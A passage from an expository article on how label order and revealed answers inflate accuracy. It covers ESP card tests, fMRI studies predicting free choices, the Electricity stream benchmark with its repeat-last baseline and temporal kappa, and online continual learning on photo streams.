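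### Balanced tests with revealed answers

A test set with 50 items in each of two classes is equivalent to the list of 100 patients. If the evaluator reveals the correct label after each item, a model that can't tell the classes apart may still reach 55.8%. To do so, it must remember the earlier labels and have learned that the classes come in equal numbers, which it could learn from training sessions balanced in the same way. The same applies to a language model whose prompt contains equal numbers of solved examples from each class. If nobody reveals the labels and the model recognises no items, the balance doesn't help it, just as a guesser without feedback can expect only five hits from Rhine's deck.

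An extra 5.8 points on one test of 100 items is within the range of luck, but pooling results makes the advantage clear. Over 50 such tests, the model would average about 2,789 correct answers out of 5,000, more than eight standard deviations above the 2,500 expected from guessing. Keeping a tally helps more on shorter tests. On ten trials with five of each answer, someone who keeps a tally averages 65%, compared with the 72% or more available to someone who knows Gellermann's 44 series.

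Diaconis and Graham showed that when one type of card is clearly more common, counting cards barely beats always naming that type. With 70 items of one class and 30 of the other, their approximation gives a gain of about 0.75 correct answers over the 70 from always giving the more common label. Counting helps most when the classes are equal, a split developers choose because it makes accuracy easy to interpret.

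Diaconis and Graham also devised a correction, called skill scoring, for experiments already run. For each guess, the analyst calculates the probability that it would be right, given the cards still in the deck. The skill score is the number of correct guesses minus the sum of these probabilities.

In their example, a guesser with feedback gets 14 cards right in a deck of ten red and ten black. An analyst who ignored the feedback would calculate that coin-tossing gets 14 or more right only 5.8% of the time. But given the feedback, the probabilities that each guess was right add up to 11.05, so the skill score is 14 − 11.05 = 2.95. Dividing by √(n/4), which is 2.24 for 20 cards, gives 1.32 standard deviations. Somebody without ESP would score at least that high about 9% of the time.

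Comparing the 14 hits instead with 12.34, the expected score of the best card counter, would be unfair to a guesser with real ability who ignored the feedback. Skill scoring adjusts only for the help that the tally could have given with the guesses actually made. It is less sensitive near the end of the deck, because correctly guessing a card that is already certain adds nothing to the score. For a two-class test the calculation is easy, because the probability for each answer is the number of remaining items with that label divided by the total number remaining.

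Evaluators who haven't run their test yet can avoid the problem by drawing each label independently, as Bar-Hillel and Attali recommended for exam keys. The classes will then be slightly uneven, so evaluators have to calculate the chance level from the actual counts. They also have to make sure the draw is random in practice, which it was not in one ESP study.

In the 1970s the parapsychologist Charles Tart built a machine to choose one of ten playing cards at random for each trial. After each guess, a light showed the guesser the right card. Ten people made 722 hits in 5,000 trials, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Three mathematicians at Tart's university, Aaron Goldman, Sherman Stein and Howard Weiner, examined the raw data. In a letter printed in The New York Review of Books in July 1977, they reported that the machine had chosen the same card twice in a row only 193 times,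 when it should have done so about 500 times.

A guesser who never named the previous card would have gained from this, but not enough to explain the result. If the other nine cards were equally likely, the guesser would be right 10.7% of the time and score about 534 hits, which accounts for 34 of the 222 extra hits. The mathematicians could not say how many of the rest came from other flaws in the machine. Martin Gardner, who published the letter in his column, pointed out that the sender could also have signalled the card by choosing when to press the button.

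The fault was easy to miss. When the mathematicians pressed the machine's button every three seconds, repeats appeared about 10% of the time, as they should. When they pressed it every 90 seconds, which was closer to the pace of the experiment, repeats were again too rare.

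## Predicting free decisions from brain scans or from the previous choice

In studies that try to predict a person's free choices, the person produces the label sequence, since each choice is the correct answer for one test item. People are poor at choosing at random. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013) note in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* that people trying to produce a random series of two options typically switch about 60% of the time. The alternation predictor would score about 60% on such a series. A well-known study predicted free choices from brain scans with the same accuracy, which started an argument about whether the scans revealed anything more than the habit of switching.

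### Pressing a button at will

In the 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet found that a change in the brain's electrical activity came a few hundred milliseconds before the moment people reported deciding to move. Critics objected that people can't time their own decisions that precisely. *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) looked for earlier signals with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels.

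People in the scanner watched a letter that changed every half-second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a left or a right button, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They pressed 21.6 seconds into a trial on average. Each person made about 100 choices over ten five-minute runs.

The researchers wanted similar numbers of left and right presses, but asking for them would have made people keep count. Instead they tested 36 volunteers beforehand and chose 14 to scan, ruling out anyone whose presses were split more unevenly than 65 to 35. They later dropped one person who favoured the right button in the scanner and another whose presses did not seem spontaneous, which left 12.

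The prediction worked in three steps:

1. For each run, the researchers estimated every voxel's average activity on left trials and on right trials, at 13 points from 10 seconds before the press to 16 seconds after it.
2. They took a small sphere of neighbouring voxels and trained a classifier on nine runs to tell left patterns from right ones. They tested it on the tenth run, and repeated this until each run had served as the test.
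3. They did the same for every position and time point, and averaged the accuracies over the 12 people.

Each run supplied one left pattern and one right pattern, so always answering "left" would score 50%. Shortly after the press, accuracy in the brain's motor areas reached 75%. Activity in two other regions, one at the very front of the brain and one further back, predicted the press with about 60% accuracy from 7 seconds before the reported decision. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so Soon and colleagues estimated that the predictive activity began up to 10 seconds before the decision. They concluded that unconscious brain activity had begun to shape the choice by then. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) repeated the experiment with a stronger scanner and 11 people, and reached 57% accuracy.

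Both teams checked whether the choices looked random. Bode and colleagues found a significant departure from randomness in only one of 110 runs, but added that the test was weak on such short runs. A run of 11 choices has ten opportunities to switch. A person who switches 65% of the time would switch nine or more times in only 9% of runs, so most of their runs would look random.

### A classifier that sees only the last choice

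Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, repeated the button experiment at the University of Glasgow without a scanner. Twenty students made 32 choices each. The researchers then used a classifier of the same type to predict each press from the previous press alone. They also repeated a 2007 experiment in which people privately chose whether to add or subtract two numbers.

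| Choice | Accuracy from brain scans | Accuracy from the previous choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right button | 60% (12 people), 57% (11 people) | 61.6% (12 people) |
| Add or subtract | 71% and 61% in two frontal regions (8 people) | 64.1% (11 people) |

A predictor fitted to each person can exploit a habit of switching or of repeating, as the rule max(r, 1 − r) implies. The classifier scored 82% on a student who switched buttons on 25 of 31 opportunities, and 79% on another who switched on only six.

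The 61.6% figure covers only the 12 students who met the original study's standard of balance. With 19 of the 20 students included, the average fell to 55.4%, which is not significantly above 50%. The remaining student had pressed the left button 31 times out of 32, which left too little to train on. For some students the classifier scored below 30%. A likely cause is a milder form of the cross-validation problem with alternating labels, where the more common label in the training data is the less common one in the test data. This would pull the average down, so 50% may be too high a baseline for this classifier.

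Selecting people who used both buttons about equally was a precaution against a predictor that always names the favourite button, but it probably made the previous press more informative. Somebody who tends to alternate rarely gets far ahead on one side, while somebody who repeats in long runs easily ends up lopsided. In the individual results, the 12 students who qualified switched on 58% of opportunities and the eight who did not switched on 36%. Part of the gap arises because a person who hardly uses one button has few chances to switch.

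Lages and Jaworska also describe how unequal button use could affect a brain scan even if the presses are independent. Suppose somebody presses right 62.5% of the time, regardless of the previous press, and the analyst keeps equal numbers of left and right trials. Most of the presses before those trials are still right presses. A right press is therefore a repeat 62.5% of the time, and a left press is a switch 62.5% of the time. If some brain region is active when people switch, a classifier could use it to classify 62.5% of trials correctly. The 2008 study averaged all the left trials and all the right trials in a run instead of discarding any, but that doesn't balance the preceding presses either.

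They recommended making all four pairs of successive choices (left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right) equally common. The previous choice then doesn't help predict the next one, and switches occur as often before left choices as before right ones. They also advised checking that the modelled blood-flow response doesn't differ between switches and repeats. In the 2013 comment, Lages and colleagues also recommended replacing the assumed chance level of 50% with a permutation test, or running separate classifications after each kind of previous choice. They wanted each person's score to exceed the accuracy achievable from button preference and switching habits.

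The comment gives an example with ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S): S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S. There are five of each, but S follows A three times out of five and A follows S three times out of four. Always predicting a switch gets six of the last nine choices right, and guessing the first brings the expected score to 65%. The example isn't evidence of a real habit, since someone who picked the best rule after seeing ten coin tosses would score about as well. Both research groups avoided this in their real analyses by testing on choices they had not used to find the rule.

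### The original group's reply

In *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* (Allefeld, Soon and colleagues, 2013), the original group analysed each person's choices separately, for the 12 people in the 2008 button experiment and 17 in a newer experiment on adding and subtracting. They predicted that each choice would be the one that had most often followed the previous choice in that person's other runs. Accuracy averaged 64% in the button experiment and 62% in the newer one. People had switched on 64.7% and 59.5% of trials, respectively, and 11 of the 12 people in the button experiment had switched more often than they repeated.

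The group nevertheless described the choices as close to random. Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, gave an entropy rate of around 0.95 bit per trial. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next choice for somebody who knows the earlier ones. A fair coin has 1 bit per toss, and strict alternation has 0. If both options are equally common and each choice depends only on the one before, with a probability s of switching, the entropy rate is

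H = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s).

This curve is very flat near s = 0.5. It is still 0.97 bit at s = 0.6 and 0.95 bit at s = 0.63. A series with an entropy rate of 0.95 bit can therefore be close to random by this measure and still allow 63% accuracy. The reply's other figure, 62–64% predictability from the previous choice, is much the same dependence on a different scale.

The two groups therefore agreed that the previous choice predicted the next one about as well as the scans did, but they disagreed about where the scans' accuracy came from. Under what Soon and colleagues call the spillover model, a trace of the last choice remains in the brain. The classifier detects this trace, which predicts the next choice only because the two choices are related.

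The group objected to this model partly because of the signal's timing. In the 2008 study, the predictive signal appeared about 12 seconds after the previous trial had ended and grew stronger with time, whereas a trace of the previous choice should fade. Lages and colleagues replied that people may recall their last choice just before making the next, which could bring the trace back.

In his dissertation, Soon (2017), *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, argued that spillover would also require the classifier to read the previous choice almost perfectly. The requirement is easy to calculate for single trials. If the classifier reads the previous choice correctly with probability a and predicts a switch, its expected accuracy is

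a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s).

With s = 0.647, an accuracy of 60% requires a = 0.84, which is higher than the 75% accuracy in the motor areas seconds after the press itself. The calculation is only a guide, because the scan classifier was judged on run averages. Allefeld and colleagues warn that its accuracy is therefore not directly comparable with a prediction of single choices.

The switching signal that Lages and Jaworska proposed was also limited in these data. The 12 people used the two buttons so evenly that even a perfect detector of switches would have predicted the correct button on only about 55% of single trials.

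The reply's main evidence is a test that Soon and colleagues ran on the old scans. They labelled every trial with the previous choice instead of the coming one, then trained and tested the classifier again. If the classifier had been picking up a trace of the previous choice, its accuracy should have risen with these labels, to roughly 80% by the calculation above or a similar one for run averages. Instead, accuracy was not significantly above chance in any region, and in the seconds before the decision it was significantly lower than with the original labels.

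This is good evidence against a simple lingering trace. The comparison somewhat favours the original labels, because the group tested only regions that had already predicted the coming choice. But a trace strong enough to produce 60% accuracy for the next choice should have shown up in those regions.

### What equal accuracies can show

Two predictors with the same accuracy can be right on different trials. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they give the same answer on 52% of two-choice trials. If one copies the other, they agree on every trial.

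The Glasgow result therefore shows that nobody needs a brain scan to reach 60% on this task, and that beating 50% doesn't prove a scan contains information missing from the record of earlier choices. It doesn't show how the scan classifier reached its score. A baseline that matches a model is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the model used one. Lages and Jaworska wrote that their results were not sufficient to dismiss the original findings.

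Trials on which the habit predicts the wrong choice can separate the two explanations. *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas* (2025) uses this approach on animals that licked to the left or right. It uses a classifier to predict their choices from video of their movements, then focuses on the trials where the prediction was wrong to separate neural activity related to the choice from activity related to movement.

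The equivalent for free choices is to score switches and repeats separately. The table shows the expected results for someone who switches 64.7% of the time.

| What the scan classifier reads | Accuracy on switches | Accuracy on repeats | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous choice, correctly 84% of the time | 84% | 16% | 60% |
| The coming choice, correctly 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% |

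The separate classifications that Lages and colleagues proposed achieve the same thing. Among trials that follow a left press, the previous choice is always "left" and can't help the classifier. The analyst would still have to balance the labels in that group, because always answering "right" would score about 65%. The main obstacle is that ten choices per run give on average only 1.6 left–left pairs and 1.6 right–right pairs, so this analysis would need many more choices from each person.

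### Later attempts

Another solution is to train the classifier on labels the participants did not choose. Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, asked 14 people to choose which of two striped patterns to imagine. Their classifiers predicted the choice up to 11 seconds ahead. Training on the previous trial's label did not give above-chance accuracy before the decision. But people switched patterns on 58.59% of trials, and the researchers acknowledged that a classifier could reach that accuracy by always predicting a switch.

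They therefore trained another classifier on separate scans, in which people saw the patterns while concentrating on something else, so it could not learn the switching habit. If it had picked up a leftover image of the last choice, it would usually have been wrong, because people usually switched. It still predicted the coming choice better than chance, though the effect was modest and appeared in fewer brain areas. This is stronger evidence than the label shift alone, but imagining one pattern might weaken its trace and make the other relatively stronger, which would also favour a switch. Koenig-Robert and Pearson doubt that their result shows an unconscious decision. They think that people may consciously choose whichever image is already slightly stronger.

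*Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* (2015) also trained a classifier on forced choices and tested it on free ones. In the larger data sets, the classifier identified two monkeys' free choices with 96% and 88% accuracy 200 milliseconds before they moved. Accuracy this close to the movement doesn't show whether a choice can be predicted seconds ahead.

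Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Willed Attention Control*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. A cue told people to attend left, attend right, or choose a side. The pattern of activity just before the cue predicted which side people would freely choose, but not the instructed sides. The prediction could still come from a trace of the previous choice. If people tend to alternate, such a trace could predict their free choices, but it would not predict the instructed sides, because the experimenters set those at random.

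Choice history and brain activity can both help explain a decision. The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) cites a later experiment by Bode and colleagues in which people judged images that were pure noise. Brain activity before the image predicted their answers, and their recent choices influenced those answers. The earlier choices seem to have shifted the starting point for the next decision. If so, the brain signal is a real precursor of the choice and also carries the influence of the previous one. Soon and colleagues accept a general version of this point, saying that the brain activity of neighbouring trials must be related in some way.

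Evidence for long-range prediction also depends on the method. *Exploring the neural correlates of spontaneity*, a conference abstract by Jeay-Bizot, Whitmarsh and colleagues, reports preliminary results in which EEG could predict a planned button press about 600 milliseconds ahead, but could not predict spontaneous choices between left and right until very close to the movement. This does not directly contradict the fMRI results, because EEG may miss the fine spatial patterns that the fMRI classifiers used.

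## Electricity prices: repeating the last label beats most trained models

In the button-press studies, researchers had to go back through their records to work out how useful the previous choice was for prediction. In data-stream learning, a branch of machine learning, the evaluator gives the model the correct label after each item. A data stream is a series of records that keeps arriving, such as sensor readings or card payments, and the model must classify each record before the next one comes. The relation between records and labels may change over time, which researchers call concept drift, so they build models that update themselves to keep up.

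The standard way to test such models is test-then-train, also known as prequential evaluation. Giannini and Della Valle (2024), in *MAcPNN*, describe three steps for each record:

1. The model predicts the label from the record's other values.
2. The evaluator compares the prediction with the true label and updates the score.
3. The model learns from the record and its true label.

Each record is therefore used first for testing and then for training. This suits models that have to learn continuously, but it also gives them the latest correct label before each new prediction.

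### Half-hourly prices in New South Wales

The Electricity data set, which Michael Harries of the University of New South Wales published in 1999, was for years the most popular test of such models. It has 45,312 records from the state's electricity market, one for every half-hour from May 1996 to December 1998. Each record gives the time, electricity demand and similar quantities, and the model must predict whether the price is "up" or "down". The label is "down" in 58% of the records.

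*How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) reports that a predictor that always repeats the last label scored 85.3%. If the labels were independent, with the same 58% and 42% class shares, it would have scored 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%. Žliobaitė also ran eleven trained methods from MOA, a software package for stream learning, and only two scored higher than 85.3%.

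The labels persist partly because Harries defined them by comparing the price with its average over the last 24 hours, as Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013) explain in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*. Many papers instead describe the task as predicting a rise or fall in the price. A price that is well above the daily average at six in the evening will usually still be above it at half past six. Bifet, Read and colleagues found that "down" follows "down" 87% of the time and "up" follows "up" 83% of the time, which gives the repeat-last predictor an accuracy of 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 85.3%. The average run lasts 1/(1 − 0.853) = 6.8 records, or nearly three and a half hours.

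Bifet and colleagues also collected 16 published results on these data. Only six were above 85.3%, and one of those came from a test on part of the data.

### How random alarms improve accuracy

Many stream methods include a drift detector, which raises an alarm when the data appear to have changed. The method then discards its model and trains a new one on recent records. Researchers often judged a detector by the accuracy of its attached classifier, and Žliobaitė showed why this fails on the Electricity data.

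Suppose a detector raises an alarm with probability ρ after each record, regardless of the data. Its classifier ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since the last alarm.

- If ρ = 0, there are no alarms. The classifier settles on "down" and scores 58%.
- If ρ = 1, there is an alarm after every record. The classifier only ever remembers one label, so it is the repeat-last predictor and scores 85.3%.
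- In between, the classifier remembers a short stretch of recent labels. The shorter the stretch, the more likely it is to lie within the current run, and the more often its commonest label is also the next one.

Remembering more labels lowers accuracy if each label repeats the previous one with probability 0.853, whichever label it is. Predicting the last label is then correct 85% of the time, while predicting the most common of the last three is correct 76% of the time. Accuracy therefore rises with the rate of alarms, even though the alarms have nothing to do with drift.

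With independent labels, more alarms would do harm, because accuracy would fall from 58% to 51%. (Žliobaitė writes that it would be 51% at every alarm rate, but always answering "down" scores 58% in any order.)

Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, repeated the demonstration with a real classifier. They used Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each input as separate evidence, together with DDM, a published detector that raises an alarm when the error rate climbs. They then replaced DDM with random alarms, at least 30 records apart, and compared the two on three versions of the Electricity data:

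- On the original data, accuracy rose with the number of random alarms, and frequent random alarms clearly beat DDM.
- In another version they kept the order of the labels but shuffled the records within each class, which removed the drift. DDM correctly found nothing to report. Random alarms still raised accuracy.
- When they shuffled everything, random alarms lowered accuracy, because each restart threw away useful training data.

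The middle version is the clearest evidence because it had no drift left to detect, so the improvement could only have come from the order of the labels.

The same effect can make a new drift detector look better than it is. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017) proposed a detector in *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* and tested it with Naive Bayes on the Electricity data. At its default setting, the detector raised 126 alarms and the classifier scored 83.5%, compared with 73.4% without a detector. At a less strict setting, it raised 265 alarms and the classifier scored 85.6%. Restarting the classifier every 100 records, without any detector, gave 84.8%. Pesaranghader and colleagues recognised this effect and declined to draw a strong conclusion from accuracy on real streams. In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Albert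 Bifet also advised against evaluating detectors only through classifiers.

### The temporal kappa

Stream researchers already had a statistic that corrects accuracy for luck, Cohen's kappa. It is (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy), where chance accuracy is what the model's answers would score in random order. On the Electricity data, the repeat-last predictor has a kappa of (0.853 − 0.513)/(1 − 0.513), or 0.70, which looks like real skill. Bifet and colleagues therefore replaced chance accuracy with the accuracy of the repeat-last predictor:

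temporal kappa = (accuracy − repeat-last accuracy) / (1 − repeat-last accuracy).

A perfect model scores 1, a model that matches the repeat-last predictor scores 0, and one that does worse than that predictor scores below 0. A positive score is the share of the repeat-last predictor's errors that the model eliminates. The table applies the formula to some of Žliobaitė's results.

| Method | Accuracy | Temporal kappa |
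|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging (a group of decision trees) | 88.6% | 0.22 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding option tree | 86.7% | 0.10 |
| Repeat-last predictor | 85.3% | 0 |
| Bagging with the ADWIN drift detector | 84.5% | −0.05 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.2% | −0.76 |
| Always "down" | 57.5% | −1.89 |

The best method made about a fifth fewer errors than the repeat-last predictor, but that lead depends on the version of the data. In the 2014 tests, which used five input variables instead of six, Leveraging Bagging also scored below the repeat-last predictor.

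The temporal kappa can mislead when one label is very common. Žliobaitė and colleagues give the example of an ozone pollution data set in which 97% of days are normal. The repeat-last predictor is 95% accurate there, so a rule that always answers "normal" gets a temporal kappa of about 0.4, although its ordinary kappa is 0. They recommend taking the square root of the product of the two kappas, and counting the result as 0 if either is negative.

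Temporal kappa also magnifies small differences in accuracy when labels rarely change. In one set of network-intrusion records, the repeat-last predictor is right 99.9% of the time, so a model that is right 99.8% of the time has a temporal kappa of −1.

### Forests and poker hands

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) reports the same defect in two other popular data sets. Forest Covertype describes 581,012 squares of land in Colorado, each 30 metres across, and the model must name the type of forest. The file has no dates or positions, but the records are probably listed in map order, so neighbouring records tend to share a forest type. Poker-hand contains about a million hands of five cards, which the model must classify as a pair, a flush and so on.

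| Data set | Repeat-last predictor | Naive Bayes with DDM | Temporal kappa of Naive Bayes with DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.33% | 81.23% | −0.28 |
| Forest Covertype | 95.07% | 88.04% | −1.43 |
| Poker-hand (MOA's copy) | 74.51% | 61.96% | −0.49 |

The Poker-hand result is odd because hands dealt from a shuffled deck are independent, so the last hand gives no information about the next. The repeat-last predictor scores 43% on the original file, as expected for independent hands. It scores about 75% on the copy that MOA distributes, and the 32 extra points come entirely from that copy's different order. Souza and colleagues could not find out who reordered the hands or why.

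They call the temporal kappa a "palliative solution" because it adjusts the score but leaves the defect in the data. They add that it suits only models that receive the true labels during the test. Some stream methods never receive those labels, while the repeat-last predictor relies on them, so a negative score doesn't show that such a method is poor at the task.

Their own remedy was to collect better data. They recorded about a million passages of flying insects through a light sensor while varying the temperature and humidity. They therefore knew when the conditions changed and could order the recordings themselves. They published eleven insect streams in a repository of 27 data sets, which also includes the older ones.

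### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) compared the repeat-last predictor with trained models on eleven streams from that repository. On the Electricity data, the repeat-last predictor scored 84.8%. Naive Bayes scored 76.3% by itself, about 82% with either of two detectors that monitor the error rate, and 86.3% when reset at regular intervals. With two detectors that monitor the inputs, it scored 86.6% and 86.7%. They argue that an improvement in accuracy does not prove that a detector has found real drift, and that frequent retraining helps because neighbouring records are alike.

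Repeating the last label does not work well on most of their streams. The repeat-last predictor had the worst median rank of the 22 methods across all eleven streams. On two of the insect streams it scored 25% and 16%, far below the trained models.

The repeat-last predictor scored 0.0% on the Rialto stream, which contains colour measurements of ten buildings beside the Rialto bridge in Venice. The model must identify the building. The dataset's makers cut each photograph into ten records, one per building. If the order of the buildings varied randomly between photographs, the last building in one would match the first in the next a tenth of the time, and the predictor would score about 1%. A score of zero suggests that the buildings always come in the same order, in which case somebody who knew that order could name every building without looking at the colours. Temporal kappa doesn't reveal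 this problem, because it equals plain accuracy when the repeat-last predictor scores zero.

Other researchers treat the dependence between records as part of what a model should learn. Žliobaitė and colleagues had already argued in 2014 that a good stream classifier should use past labels as well as inputs, and they proposed a correction for any model that gives probabilities:

P(up | inputs, last label) ∝ P(up | inputs) × P(up | last label) / P(up).

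Suppose a model gives "up" a probability of 60% from the demand figures, and the last label was "down". The weight for "up" is 0.60 × 0.13/0.42 = 0.19, and the weight for "down" is 0.40 × 0.87/0.58 = 0.60. The corrected probability of "up" is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.60), or 24%, so the prediction changes to "down". This correction greatly improved the ordinary classifiers on the Electricity and Covertype data, but they still only matched or slightly beat the repeat-last predictor.

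Giannini, D'Andrea and Della Valle (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, built new streams that need a different kind of memory. They took hourly air-quality readings from Seoul, weather records from Idaho and the power use of a French household, and labelled each reading by comparing it with earlier ones. For example, a label might indicate whether nitrogen dioxide is above its median for the last five hours. They changed the rule several times in each stream to create drift. They also used an artificial stream in which each label is the most common of five successive raw labels.

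They compared several methods, including a group of decision trees that receives past labels as extra inputs and MAGIC Net, their own neural network, which carries information from one record to the next. The table gives their results as Cohen's kappa at the end of the stretch of records each rule covers, using runs in which the models were given the exact points where the rules changed. If the two labels are equally common, the repeat-last predictor's kappa is 2r − 1, where r is the share of labels that repeat the previous one.

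| Stream | Labels that repeat | Repeat-last predictor (2r − 1) | Trees with past labels | MAGIC Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 86.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Weather | 71.3% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Air quality | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Household power | 51.3% | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

On the first three streams, the trees scored almost the same as repeating the last label. Giannini and colleagues likewise conclude that the trees relied too much on previous labels. The household stream is the best test of memory because repeating the last label barely helps there, and a model must still remember earlier readings to answer correctly.

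Test-then-train is still the usual procedure, but it assumes that labels arrive immediately, which is often untrue in practice. Prati and de Faria (2026) give the example of payment fraud, which a bank may confirm only weeks later, in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. They propose a provisional score that counts each unconfirmed record according to the model's own probabilities, and show that the score's error depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are.

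A delay also weakens the repeat-last predictor. If each Electricity label depended only on the one before, the chance that two labels k steps apart agree would be

0.513 + 0.487 × 0.70^k,

where 0.70 is 0.87 + 0.83 − 1. Repeating the latest known label would then score 85% when that label is one step old, 75% at two steps, 63% at four and 54% at eight, which is four hours. (The real figures would rise again at around 24 hours, because demand follows a daily cycle.) A fair baseline for a model that receives its labels late is therefore a repeat-last predictor with the same delay.

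## Image streams: a classifier that never sees the images

Image recognition researchers study data streams under the name online continual learning. A neural network receives a long series of images in small batches and must learn from each batch without losing what it learned from earlier ones. Training on new data tends to erase older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Online Continual Learning* (Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 methods for this setting. One common remedy for forgetting is replay, which means storing old images and training on them again.

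Developers often judge how fast a network adapts by its online accuracy, the share of right answers in a test-then-train evaluation. The evaluation works as it did for the electricity models, but with a batch of images at a time instead of a single record. The network has never seen the images it is tested on, but if neighbouring images tend to share a label, it can still do well by remembering recent labels.

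### Photographs in order of upload

Two large collections of photographs serve as streams. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) built one in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* by taking about 580,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks from a public dataset and sorting them by upload time. The other stream has 39 million photographs from Flickr, and the network must predict which of just over 700 areas each one comes from.

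People tend to upload photographs in batches. Someone back from a holiday may post thirty pictures of the same temple within a few minutes, so many pictures with the same label appear close together in the stream.

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, measured how well this order alone predicts the labels. Their blind classifier never receives an image and answers with the most common of the last K labels. They chose K on a separate part of the stream. On the landmarks, K = 1 worked best, which makes the blind classifier a repeat-last predictor, and it scored 50%. On photo location, it scored 17% with K = 10.

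Hammoud and colleagues compare these scores with random baselines of 0.01% and 2%. The 0.01% baseline is what a uniform guess among 10,788 landmarks would score. A uniform guess among 700 areas would score about 0.14%, so the 2% baseline may come from always naming the most common area. Neither baseline is necessarily the best score available from label frequencies alone. Some landmarks are far more common than others, so always naming the most common one would beat 0.01%. A score of 50% is still far too high for label frequencies to explain.

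The labels also persist for longer than you would expect from the 50% figure. If each landmark label depended only on the one before, the chance that an unbroken run lasted another ten photographs would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But Hammoud and colleagues had to look 256 photographs ahead before the recent labels stopped helping, and 16,384 ahead for photo location. Some albums are probably very long, and photographs from people uploading at the same time would be interleaved, so a landmark can come back many times within a few hundred photographs without appearing in consecutive ones.

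### Networks that lean on recent labels

Hammoud and colleagues then built a trained network, OverAdapt, to exploit the order as fully as possible. Its design rests on two choices:

- It trains only on the newest images in the stream and never goes back to older ones.
- It trains only the last layer of the network, which turns a numerical description of the image into a score for each class. The rest of the network, already trained on a billion Instagram pictures, stays fixed, so overfitting to recent images can't damage it.

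The last layer can pick up the order of the labels because of how training changes its weights. Each class has one weight per image feature, and its score is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. When the network trains on a picture of the temple, the update adds a multiple of that picture's features to the temple's weights. The features in this type of network are never negative, so this raises the temple's score for almost any later picture, especially similar ones. After a batch full of temples, the network is more likely to label the next picture "temple", whatever it shows.

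OverAdapt reached 82% online accuracy on the landmarks and 27% on photo location. On the landmarks it beat the best earlier method, Prabhu and colleagues' ACM, by more than 30 points. ACM stores the features of every past image and labels a new image by a vote among the most similar ones.

Hammoud and colleagues also tested each network at the end of the stream on held-out photographs from the whole period, a measure they call information retention. The table gives both results for OverAdapt and two variants, with the blind classifier for comparison.

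| Method | Online accuracy: landmarks | Online accuracy: location | Retention: landmarks | Retention: location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt (newest images, last layer only) | 82% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| Newest images, whole network trained | 78% | 24% | 7% | 1% |
| Random past images, whole network trained | 34% | 14% | 42% | 18% |
| Blind classifier | 50% | 17% | – | – |

OverAdapt had forgotten almost everything by the end, while the network in the third row could still recognise 42% of the landmark pictures. But the third-row network's online accuracy was lower than that of a classifier that never sees a picture, so a developer who looked only at online accuracy would have kept the wrong network.

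OverAdapt's lead over its rivals is not a clean comparison because it started from better features than they did. The rivals had been pretrained on the smaller ImageNet collection. The second and third rows are more informative because they use the same network and starting point and differ only in which stored images the network trains on. Switching from random past images to the newest ones raised online accuracy on the landmarks by 44 points and lowered retention by 35 points. Training on the newest images was already common practice, so Hammoud and colleagues worry that earlier methods may have gained accuracy in the same way without anyone intending it.

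The networks may have used the pictures as well as the labels. OverAdapt must have done so, because it scored 32 points more than the blind classifier on the landmarks, although it had to label 64 photographs at a time before it received any of their true labels. Two photographs from one album often show the same building in the same light, and a network can match them without being able to recognise that building from another side or in another season.

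An experiment on photo location separates the two sources. Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, trained a network that can consult the last 512 photographs together with their labels. They then removed one kind of information at a time:

- With the earlier labels but no pictures, it scored 18%, close to the blind classifier's 17%.
- With the current picture but no access to earlier photographs, it scored 19%.
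- With both, it scored 59%, and 70% with better image features.

Using the recent labels and the picture together gives a much higher score than the sum of their separate scores. The recent labels probably narrow the answer to a few places, and the picture indicates which of them fits. If five people are uploading albums at once, the blind classifier can't identify whose photograph comes next, but a network that sees the picture often can.

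### Testing further ahead

The temporal kappa rescales accuracy so that the repeat-last predictor scores zero. It would not have changed the ranking of these networks, because on any one stream it increases with accuracy. OverAdapt would still rank first on the landmarks, with a temporal kappa of (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

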